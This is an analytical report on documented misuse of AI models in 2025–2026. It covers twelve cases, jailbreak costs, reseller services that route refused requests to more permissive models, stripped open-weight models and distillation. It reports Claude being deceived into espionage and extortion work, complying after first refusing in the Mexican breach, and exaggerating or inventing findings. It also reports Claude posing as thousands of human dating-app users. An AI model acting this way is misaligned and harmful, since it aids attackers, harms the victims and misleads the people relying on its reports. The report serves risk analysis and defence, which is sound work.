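Spies, extortionists, weapons developers in Yemen and ordinary users of a social network have misused closed models. The largest documented harms are stolen personal data and sexualised images of real people. In most cases the model let a few people do the work of many, and it appears to have given them an ability they would otherwise have lacked in only a few cases. There is also little evidence about the newest models. Among the cases Anthropic published in September 2026, only one involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and that was an attempt at distillation.

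### Twelve cases from 2025 and 2026

The most detailed accounts come from Anthropic, which gives each group it investigates a number beginning with GTG. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a data extortion campaign, and its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers an operation by Chinese spies. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table adds three cases that police, outside researchers or the public revealed.

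| Who and when | Model | Safeguards | Who found it | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber in Las Vegas, 1 January 2025 | ChatGPT | No known bypass | Police, after the attack | Seven slight injuries and the bomber's own death |
| Extortionist (GTG-2002), about a month in mid-2025 | Claude | Bypassed by deception | Anthropic | At least 17 organisations potentially affected |
| Chinese state-sponsored group (GTG-1002), September 2025 | Claude | Bypassed by deception | Anthropic | Intrusions at a handful of about 30 targets |
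| Intruder in Mexican government systems, late December 2025 to mid-February 2026 | Claude and ChatGPT | Claude objected, then complied | Gambit Security | 195 million records stolen |
| Users of X, late December 2025 to January 2026 | Grok | Mostly never triggered | The public | About three million sexualised images, by one estimate |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group, 2026, including three weeks on one stolen key | Claude | Unclear | Anthropic | Over a terabyte stolen from one technology provider |
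| Russian spies, by August 2026 | Claude | Unclear | Anthropic | Email from at least eight organisations and over 300,000 identity records |
| Lone French-speaking hacktivist, a month in spring 2026 | Claude | Unclear | Anthropic | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Dating-app company, two weeks observed in April 2026 | Claude and others | Never triggered | Anthropic | At least 25,000 people drawn into chats with fake users |
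| Weapons developers in Yemen, by August 2026 | Claude | Blocked many requests but missed others | Anthropic | A rocket test, which apparently failed |
| Consultant working with Mali's intelligence service, by August 2026 | Claude | Unclear | Anthropic | A surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards |
| Bird-flu researcher, several weeks, found in May 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Stronger models blocked the work | Anthropic | None known |

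The extortionist used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into networks, sort the stolen files and write ransom notes. The victims included government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude also read their financial records to suggest what each might pay, and the demands ranged from $75,000 to over $500,000. The report does not include what anyone paid, so the financial harm is unknown.

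In the espionage case, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. They misled Claude about the purpose of the work, and the deception worked until the sustained attack triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

Claude's errors also hampered the spies. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting stolen passwords that didn't work. The operators had to check every result, which is easier for a professional intelligence team than for a novice.

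The Mexican intrusion did more measurable damage than either of these. According to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026), the attacker stole 195 million citizen records from at least nine public bodies and took over hundreds of internal systems. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the total probably includes more than one record for some people.

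Accounts of the attack differ. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reported in February that it had lasted roughly a month. Expert Insights dates it from late December to mid-February, about seven weeks, and describes a single hacker. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* says it lasted two and a half months and describes a small group. Live Science also names OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as one of the tools. According to TechBriefly's *195 million Mexican taxpayer records exposed in Claude driven breach* (2026), OpenAI said its tools had refused to comply. Both could be true if OpenAI's models refused only some requests.

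Claude at first refused, warning the user about malicious intent, but later complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks, according to researchers Schneier quotes in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. The researchers worked for Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up that sells protection against such attacks and gains from publicity about them. But Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved, which supports the central claim that someone had misused Claude.

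### Misuse that needed no jailbreak

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of women, and some of children, into sexualised images. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

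Most of these users needed no jailbreak, because xAI allowed Grok to do what they asked. On 9 January xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, and a few days later it said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. It could have made both decisions before the images spread. Open-weight image models had been able to make such pictures for years, but Grok made them free and easy to produce on a network that already had the victims' photographs and an audience.

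The dating-app fraud was also hard for the safeguards to detect, because each conversation looked like ordinary role-play. A Chinese company advertised that everyone on its apps was human, but Claude was playing more than 4,700 of them. Claude couldn't see the advertising, and it stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled.

Violent attackers have also consulted chatbots. Police said the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him public information along with warnings. Four months later a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. According to the FBI's court papers, he had researched explosives with an unnamed AI chat program. Neither case shows that the attacker needed the chatbot, since people built bombs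 from printed manuals and websites long before such chatbots existed.

In a third attack, in February 2026, a person whom OpenAI had banned from ChatGPT killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had issued the ban eight months earlier, in June 2025, over messages about gun violence, but decided that the messages didn't justify a call to the police. Its monitoring had found a dangerous user, but a ban only cuts off access to a model, which does little if the user's plans don't depend on it.

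In biology, the safeguards worked in one case and did not apply in another. Anthropic's classifiers blocked its stronger models from helping the bird-flu researcher plan experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals. The researcher used two weak models instead, and Anthropic judges that they gave mostly clerical help. In the other case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a customer's entire grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. No classifier blocked the work, because the proposal was about weakening a virus.

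The same knowledge could help someone strengthen a virus, though Anthropic doesn't accuse either scientist of intending harm. The company concludes that it can safely offer such abilities only to users it has vetted.

### Services that resell models under other names

The customer with the grant application reached Claude through a reseller. This reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Such services give access to people who couldn't open an account themselves, and many use the stolen credentials and fake accounts described in the previous section.

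Another platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Its developer built a fallback that sent biology requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them, so the limits on what customers could get depended on the least restrictive model the platform could reach. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the network, but the operator returned within days.

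Criminals also sell chatbots under their own brand names. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two services sold as WormGPT. One was built on Grok, a closed model, and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Two services are far too few to estimate how the market divides between closed and open-weight models, and Anthropic doesn't report that split either.

Any estimate would also be unreliable, because a seller can change the underlying model without telling anyone, so counting services by the model they advertise can give the wrong answer. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their Claude logins. Anthropic says Moonshot AI did the reverse, forwarding almost 300,000 requests to Claude in ten days from customers who thought they were using its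 Kimi model, and showing them Claude's answers.

### Did the models add ability or only speed?

Anthropic says that none of the cyber operations in its 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and fake login pages, as attackers did before AI. Similarly, the GTG-1002 spies relied mostly on free tools that security testers use. In both cases, the models mainly did work that people would otherwise have done.

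But saving enough labour can let an attacker do something they otherwise could not do in time. Suppose a campaign takes 2,000 hours of skilled work, or 50 weeks for one person working 40 hours a week. If a model did 90% of the work, the top of Anthropic's estimate for GTG-1002, that person would need only five weeks. The attacker could therefore finish within a four-month lag, AISI's shortest estimate, only with the model's help. Checking the model's false claims would use up some of the time saved.

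The hacktivist in the table, for example, was one person who attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The same person built a search engine with tens of millions of entries for looking up individuals in leaked data. Anthropic thinks campaigns like this would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

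That case also comes closer to showing a new ability. Claude helped the hacktivist develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites, and the attack worked on at least four sites. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used Claude to search network equipment for unknown flaws, and one of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible ones in a month. The kinds of attack were familiar, but nobody could have patched these flaws in advance. We don't know whether the hacktivist or the group would have found them without Claude.

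Some evidence suggests that skill matters less than it used to. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score that combined the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The user's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of its variation. However, the score measures how worrying an account looks, so a novice with a high score may still fail.

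Most of these users wanted help with preparation. About 67% used Claude to develop malware, but only 6.5% used it to move through a network after breaking in. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the rise.

Producing more propaganda doesn't always do more harm, because people still have to read it. A French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified attracted few real readers.

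### Would an open model have served?

Some of these projects used models or tools that could run without Claude. The consultant in Mali used Claude to write the surveillance system, but the system runs on a local model on the customer's own computers. Anthropic's ban stopped the programming and left the surveillance in place. A Chinese developer of software for attacking air defences also ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude. Before Anthropic banned the weapons developers in Yemen, they had built simulation tools that worked offline.

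Other attackers worked hard to get access to Claude. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen routes to a version Anthropic hadn't yet released, and all of them failed. He presumably expected it to be better than anything he could download. But an attacker might choose a stolen account with access to an ordinary Claude model even if a free model were just as capable, because he can sell the access, someone else pays for the computing, and the attack appears to come from the account's owner.

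The closed model probably gave the attacker in the Mexican intrusion a head start, perhaps of several months. The intrusion began in December 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The open-weight GLM-5.2, which matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short cyber tasks but not its long ones, came out in June 2026. Someone planning the same intrusion in late 2026 could probably do much of it with a downloaded model. The open-weight models available in December 2025 were weaker, so the attacker would have had to do more of the work by hand.

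### What goes unrecorded

Claude appears in ten of the table's twelve rows, and Anthropic found nine of the cases. Anthropic investigates misuse and publishes unusually long reports about it, so misuse of Claude is better documented than misuse of competing models. The table therefore doesn't show that criminals use Claude the most.

Misuse of open-weight models is even harder to observe. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, its developer receives no requests and has no account to ban. Investigators may not learn that an attacker used the model unless they seize the computer or find traces in the attack. Suppose attackers ran 1,000 campaigns with closed models and 1,000 with downloaded ones, and investigators discovered 20% of the first group and 1% of the second. The public record would contain 200 closed-model cases and 10 open-model cases, so closed models would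 seem to account for about 95% of the misuse when their true share was half.

Some closed-model cases are also more likely than others to enter the record. Careful attackers are less likely to appear in it, and providers see less when a customer's contract bars them from keeping conversations. Companies also choose which of their discoveries to publish. Anthropic says the cases it publishes are the most notable and novel it has found and aren't typical, so they probably exaggerate how serious ordinary misuse is. The total amount of misuse is larger than any report shows.

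The near-absence of cases on Anthropic's newest models is weak evidence for the same reasons, and because the period was short. The September report covers activity disrupted up to August 2026, and the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about two months of that time. Fable 5's stronger safeguards may have worked, but attackers may also have needed more time to get past them, or investigators may have needed more time to notice the misuse.

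### A laboratory trial with novices

Unlike case reports, a randomised trial can show what an attacker would have achieved without a model, because it gives similar people different tools and compares the results. Hong and colleagues published one in February 2026, in which 153 novices did biology tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet.

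In the AI group, 5.2% completed the full sequence of work, the trial's main measure, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people compared with five. The models therefore didn't turn many beginners into competent laboratory workers. But with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A standard calculation suggests that a trial of this size would miss even a doubling of the success rate about three times in four.

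The researchers also combined results across the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the range of uncertainty includes no benefit. Even a small gain could matter if it built up over a long project. With three independent tasks, a 1.4-fold gain on each would nearly triple the chance of completing all three. In that case, about 14 people in the AI group should have finished, but only about four did. So either the gain per task was smaller or it didn't build up in this way.

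The trial is a much weaker guide to the models of late 2026. Anthropic says its 2025 models, including Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer say this of its current models. Better models may be more accurate at explaining a failed experiment or better at planning the next one, though a novice still has to handle the cells and equipment. A new trial should include one group using the public version of a current model and another using the same model without its filters. The difference between the groups would show how much a jailbreak helps a beginner.

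## Is a bypassed closed model as dangerous as an open one?

A bypassed closed model is about as useful as an open-weight model of the same ability to an attacker who needs only a few answers. It is less useful to one who needs weeks of help, because the provider may notice and cut off access. The best objection to the argument about the lag is that a jailbreak spreads a capability less widely and less permanently than an open release does, because a provider can monitor and withdraw API access but nobody can recall downloaded weights.

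### What a provider can take back

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety group, wrote the framework with Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people were downloading OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month.

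The table compares a closed model whose safeguards an attacker has bypassed with an open-weight model that he runs on his own machines.

| | Bypassed closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The provider may notice the misuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Logging | The provider may keep the conversations | Only the attacker has records |
| Bans | The provider can close the account | There is no account to close |
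| Repair | A fix reaches all users at once | The attacker can keep the old copy |
| Usage limits | The provider caps messages or requests | The hardware sets the limit |
| Price | A subscription or a charge per token | A free download, plus hardware |
| Privacy | The provider may read the requests | Nobody else sees them |
| Alteration | Only through a fine-tuning service | The attacker can retrain it freely |
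| Permanence | Until the provider withdraws it | As long as anyone keeps a copy |

Someone who rents an open-weight model from a hosting company falls between the two. The host can log the customer's requests and close the account, but the customer can use the same weights at another host.

Open-weight developers can also keep some control for a while by selling API access first. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered it more widely through an API, and finally published the weights. Moonshot AI served Kimi K3 for 11 days in July 2026 before publishing the weights. A developer that discovers a danger during this stage can still withhold the weights.

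The middle column of the table lists what a provider could do, but being able to see misuse helps little if the provider doesn't look for it. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 biological research efforts. Most were civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses. The developer of a downloaded model couldn't have done this review. But Anthropic couldn't tell from seeing the work whether anyone meant harm.

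### One conversation or a long campaign

Suppose a provider has a 2% chance (an invented number) of catching an attacker on each day he uses the model. If he needs only one day, he has a 98% chance of finishing before the provider catches him. If he needs 60 days, his chance is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%.

A ban can't take back an answer, so it may come too late to keep harmful knowledge from a user. But some biological work takes much longer than one conversation. Singh notes that the bird-flu researcher whom Anthropic banned exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Someone making a pathogen would probably also need help when an experiment failed, and each new question would give the provider another chance to notice. A person planning a simple attack with a known poison might not need that help.

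A cyber campaign usually needs continued access to the model, because the attacker meets new obstacles on each network and the model carries out much of the attack itself. It may also need many attempts. OpenAI's researchers estimated that gpt-oss-120b would need about 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker practising on his own machines pays only for the computing, but the same attempts through an API could leave a long record in the provider's logs.

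The 30% figure holds only if a ban ends the campaign. An attacker who has spare accounts and loses three days after each ban should expect 1.2 bans during 60 days of work, and would finish about four days late. Bans therefore do little against a well-prepared attacker unless the provider also patches the jailbreak, warns the victims or recognises the attacker when he returns.

### Three kinds of attacker

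*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. An impulsive individual, a skilled criminal group and a state differ in nearly all of these, so the rows of the table matter to them differently.

An impulsive individual may be angry this week and calmer next month, so a refusal, a message limit or a ban might be enough to stop him. He can afford a subscription and may not think about privacy, and the provider's logs could identify him if somebody reads them in time and calls the police. Later repairs to the closed model and the permanence of open weights hardly affect him, because he acts within days.

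He also can't run the largest open-weight models at home. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, which is as much as 47 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. A model that fits on his computer is much smaller and usually less capable.

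The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards. That is only partly reassuring because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one skilled team can remove them and publish the modified model for everyone. A shared jailbreak also helps others get around a closed model's safeguards, but the provider can eventually block it.

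A skilled criminal group can rent enough hardware to run a large open-weight model, and it may already have stolen accounts for closed ones, so price and a single ban matter little to it. It matters more when the provider fixes a jailbreak, because a group that loses its jailbreak halfway through an extortion campaign has to find another or finish with a weaker model. Usage limits can slow the group down if it attacks dozens of companies at once, and logs can help the police trace it later.

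With a downloaded model, the group avoids these interruptions and can retrain the model for its own work. The group would probably prefer a closed model only for tasks that the best open-weight model can't yet do. Those are the tasks that matter during the lag, so a bypass is most useful to the group when it must also accept the risk of discovery.

A state intelligence service can buy hardware, open many accounts and employ people to find new jailbreaks, so price, usage limits, account bans and jailbreak fixes are minor obstacles. A larger one is that the service's requests may reveal its targets and methods to a foreign company, as happened when Anthropic mapped the Chinese espionage operation of September 2025. With open weights, the service can work in secret, retrain the model on its own data and keep using it for years, even if a rival government orders the developer to cut off foreigners.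 Of the three attackers, a state gains the most from being able to alter a model. But a state that already has its own frontier model may need neither a bypassed closed model nor an open one.

### How willing is an open model without safeguards?

Tech Against Terrorism ran the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models (23 open-weight and four closed), including versions of Claude, GPT, Llama, Qwen, Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek. The pilot covered 26 of the 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism that the organisation had listed.

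Each test was a single written request, with no jailbreak and no second attempt. The testers wrote versions of the requests with harmful, neutral and benign stated purposes. They judged whether an answer gave real help by comparing it with what a competent person could find by searching the web for a similar amount of time.

The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of answers, they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it in full. About a third of all answers gave practical help beyond what a web search would find. Compliance ranged from 17% to 42% depending on the stated purpose. The models refused about 80% of requests on explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests on planning, autonomous operations and avoiding detection.

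Open-weight models were not always less safe as released. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. But the pilot also included two open-weight models whose safeguards third parties had removed. These complied with 89% and 100% of the requests, and anyone could download them from public repositories.

Two models are a small sample, but the result is unsurprising when someone has deliberately removed a model's refusals. The closed models in the pilot still had their safeguards, so the result doesn't show that a stripped open model complies more often than a jailbroken closed one. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request in its test, so a good bypass can make a closed model about as compliant as the stripped models were.

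Removing refusals can damage a model's performance, as some jailbreaks do. The pilot's figures for the two stripped models measure how often the models complied with requests, not how much an attacker could do with the answers.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model extensively but couldn't build one like it from scratch.

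The researchers first retrained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on them fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model.

In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average. Extra training hardly improved its hacking, mainly because the model used its time poorly and abandoned promising approaches. Both it and o3 failed every simulated network attack unless the researchers gave them hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model didn't reach the company's High level in either subject, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

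So the case for releasing gpt-oss rested on its limited ability, since the test had shown that its refusals wouldn't last. That case weakens as models improve. In November 2026 OpenAI rated its closed GPT-6.2 models High in biology, so an open-weight model of equal ability would presumably fail the test that gpt-oss passed. Wallace and colleagues anticipated this problem, and also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could add up to a large increase in risk.

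Soon after OpenAI released gpt-oss, other people did part of what the company had simulated and published hundreds of versions without safeguards, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. No catastrophe is known to have followed, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against treating this as evidence of safety, because people may recognise that a model is dangerous only after someone has misused it.

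Later work has looked for defences that survive retraining. Tse and colleagues consider removing dangerous material from the training data one of the most durable, because an attacker can't reactivate something the model never learned. The attacker can still supply the missing information, though.

OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss, yet the model was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. This result seems to count against this approach, but the remaining data may have been enough for the model to learn from.

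Moonshot went further with K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and removed cyber-related data from its training. The Indian Express reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without this protection scored 90.5%. K3.1 Pro therefore failed twice as many tasks as the unprotected version, but it still did better than its predecessor. Nobody had independently verified the figures, and they don't measure how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore.

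### The weakest provider

If one company's safeguards stop an attacker, he can try another company's model. The least protected model that is good enough for his purpose therefore sets the level of protection. If bypassing model *i* costs *P*ᵢ and the model has ability *A*ᵢ, an attacker who needs ability *c* pays:

the lowest *P*ᵢ among all models with *A*ᵢ ≥ *c*

At FAR.AI's average prices, an attacker pays $58 for a jailbreak if Grok 4.5 is good enough and $278 if he needs Gemini 3.1 Pro. Doubling the cost of jailbreaking Claude Fable 5 would change neither figure. Once an open-weight model reaches the same ability, he pays only to run it, and to remove its safeguards if nobody else has.

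Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, made a similar argument after Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with only basic training make biological weapons. Adler, who had led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, expected other developers to match the model within months and didn't expect all of them to take the same precautions. He uses the term "adoption problem" for the difficulty of getting every relevant developer to use safe practices.

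Weakly protected models can also make well-protected ones easier to attack. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may be able to study open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. In that case, a new open-weight model with ability below *c* could still lower *P*ᵢ for a better closed model.

The argument is weaker when the model that refuses least isn't capable enough for the attack. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits, but on average it reached only step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. An attacker whose plan depended on the later steps would still have had a reason to bypass the safeguards of a better-protected model.

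Searching for a weak model also takes time and leaves traces. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race in which the attacker may find a vulnerable model, give up, or attract enough attention to be caught. If he tried five providers and each had an independent 20% chance of noticing him, at least one would notice about 67% of the time. But that provider could ban him only from its own service, and the others would learn about him only if it shared its findings, as Anthropic says it does where appropriate.

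An attacker can find a permissive model faster by starting at the bottom of FAR.AI's public ranking, although the ranking also gives the developers there a reason to improve. Software can do the searching too, as on the resale platform that passed biology requests to a more permissive model when Claude refused them. Singh reports that one request Claude blocked there was for a grant proposal on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily.

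Tech Against Terrorism expects a further risk from open-weight models stripped of their safeguards. Someone with enough hardware could host one in a country with lax rules and sell access to anyone with an account. Customers wouldn't need their own hardware or a jailbreak, and the host would have little reason to report them.

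## Does API access make open weights arrive sooner?

API access probably brings open-weight models sooner, because rival developers can train their own models on a closed model's answers. Nobody has shown how much sooner. If the effect is large, selling access greatly shortens the wait for open weights for everyone, including attackers who could never have got past the closed model's safeguards.

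### How long is the lag?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index of general ability. On this index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch calculates a lag for each day and averages the results. For each day, it finds the open-weight model with the highest score so far and the last date on which the frontier was not clearly ahead of that model. The lag is the number of days from that date to the day being measured. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations.

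That rule is lenient. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which was already five months old. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

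AISI's figure of four to seven months for cyberattack is not directly comparable with Epoch's, because AISI compares release dates. Suppose an open developer releases a model every four months, and each one matches closed models released three months earlier. AISI's method would give a lag of three months. By Epoch's method, the lag would grow from three months to almost seven before the next release, and would average about five.

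Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the leading open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the cyber scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

| Who measured | Ability | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, from others' data | General | To late 2025 | 4 to 8 months |
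| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | Cyber | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The tests in the last two rows differ too much to show that the cyber lag has grown since the summer. Epoch thinks its general estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models.

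### What an average can hide

An open model that trails by three months in nine skills and by 13 months in a tenth has an average lag of four months. If the tenth skill is the dangerous one, defenders have much more time than the average suggests. They can also have less time than it suggests if an open developer concentrates on a dangerous skill.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is among the open models that can do many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), but it was much weaker at attacking software. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, and scored how far each model got towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32%. The leading American models averaged 76% with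 their safeguards off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Kimi K3 is much further behind the American models on the most serious cyber result, running its own code on the target, than the overall scores of 32% against 76% suggest. The American models achieved that result on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did.

An open model can be dangerous even if it trails the frontier, though. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because a published fix shows an attacker where the flaw is, but people were still running the unpatched browser.

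None of these figures is for biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber result to other skills.

### What distillation passes on

A developer can train its own model on a closed model's answers, or it can have the stronger closed model grade its own model's attempts and train on those grades. Developers routinely use these methods with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about using them on a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

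Some skills pass across much better than others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models that learned from its answers:

| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
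| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored nearly as high as R1 in mathematics but almost a third lower in science. A likely reason is that the mathematics problems mostly require a method, which a small model can learn, while the science questions also require knowing many facts. Epoch would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

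Models also learn some skills by trial and error, for example by attempting thousands of programming tasks and finding out which attempts work. Copying another model's answers is a poor substitute for this, so the developer still needs the tasks, the software to run them and the computing power.

Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation lets a developer reach broad frontier ability with several times less computing. That would not be enough to close the gap in resources. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

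### Can harmless answers teach a dangerous skill?

Safeguards on a closed model might limit what an open model can learn from its answers. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so the training data would have included few answers of that kind. This would explain why Kimi K3 was good at programming but poor at exploits.

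The test results fit this explanation, but Moonshot may also have put less work into exploits, or exploits may be harder to learn. The difference between the two lags also depends on which rule Epoch uses to measure the general lag. Its six to seven months for cyber is well above its four-month general lag, but barely above the six months it gets with the stricter rule.

Even a perfect filter would not keep all the dangerous skill out of the student model. Attacking a network requires reading code, fixing programs that fail and keeping track of a long plan, and a developer can collect harmless answers that teach all of these. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Its general skill at long tasks may have helped, wherever Moonshot got it. So filters on a closed model may delay the most specialised abilities in open models but do little to delay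 the general skills that an attack also needs.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What it allegedly wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
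| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Programming, tool use, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and tool use |

Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It says it detected MiniMax's campaign before the company had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The evidence is specific, but outsiders can't check most of it because Anthropic holds the logs. Anthropic also competes with these companies and uses the case to argue for tighter export controls on chips.

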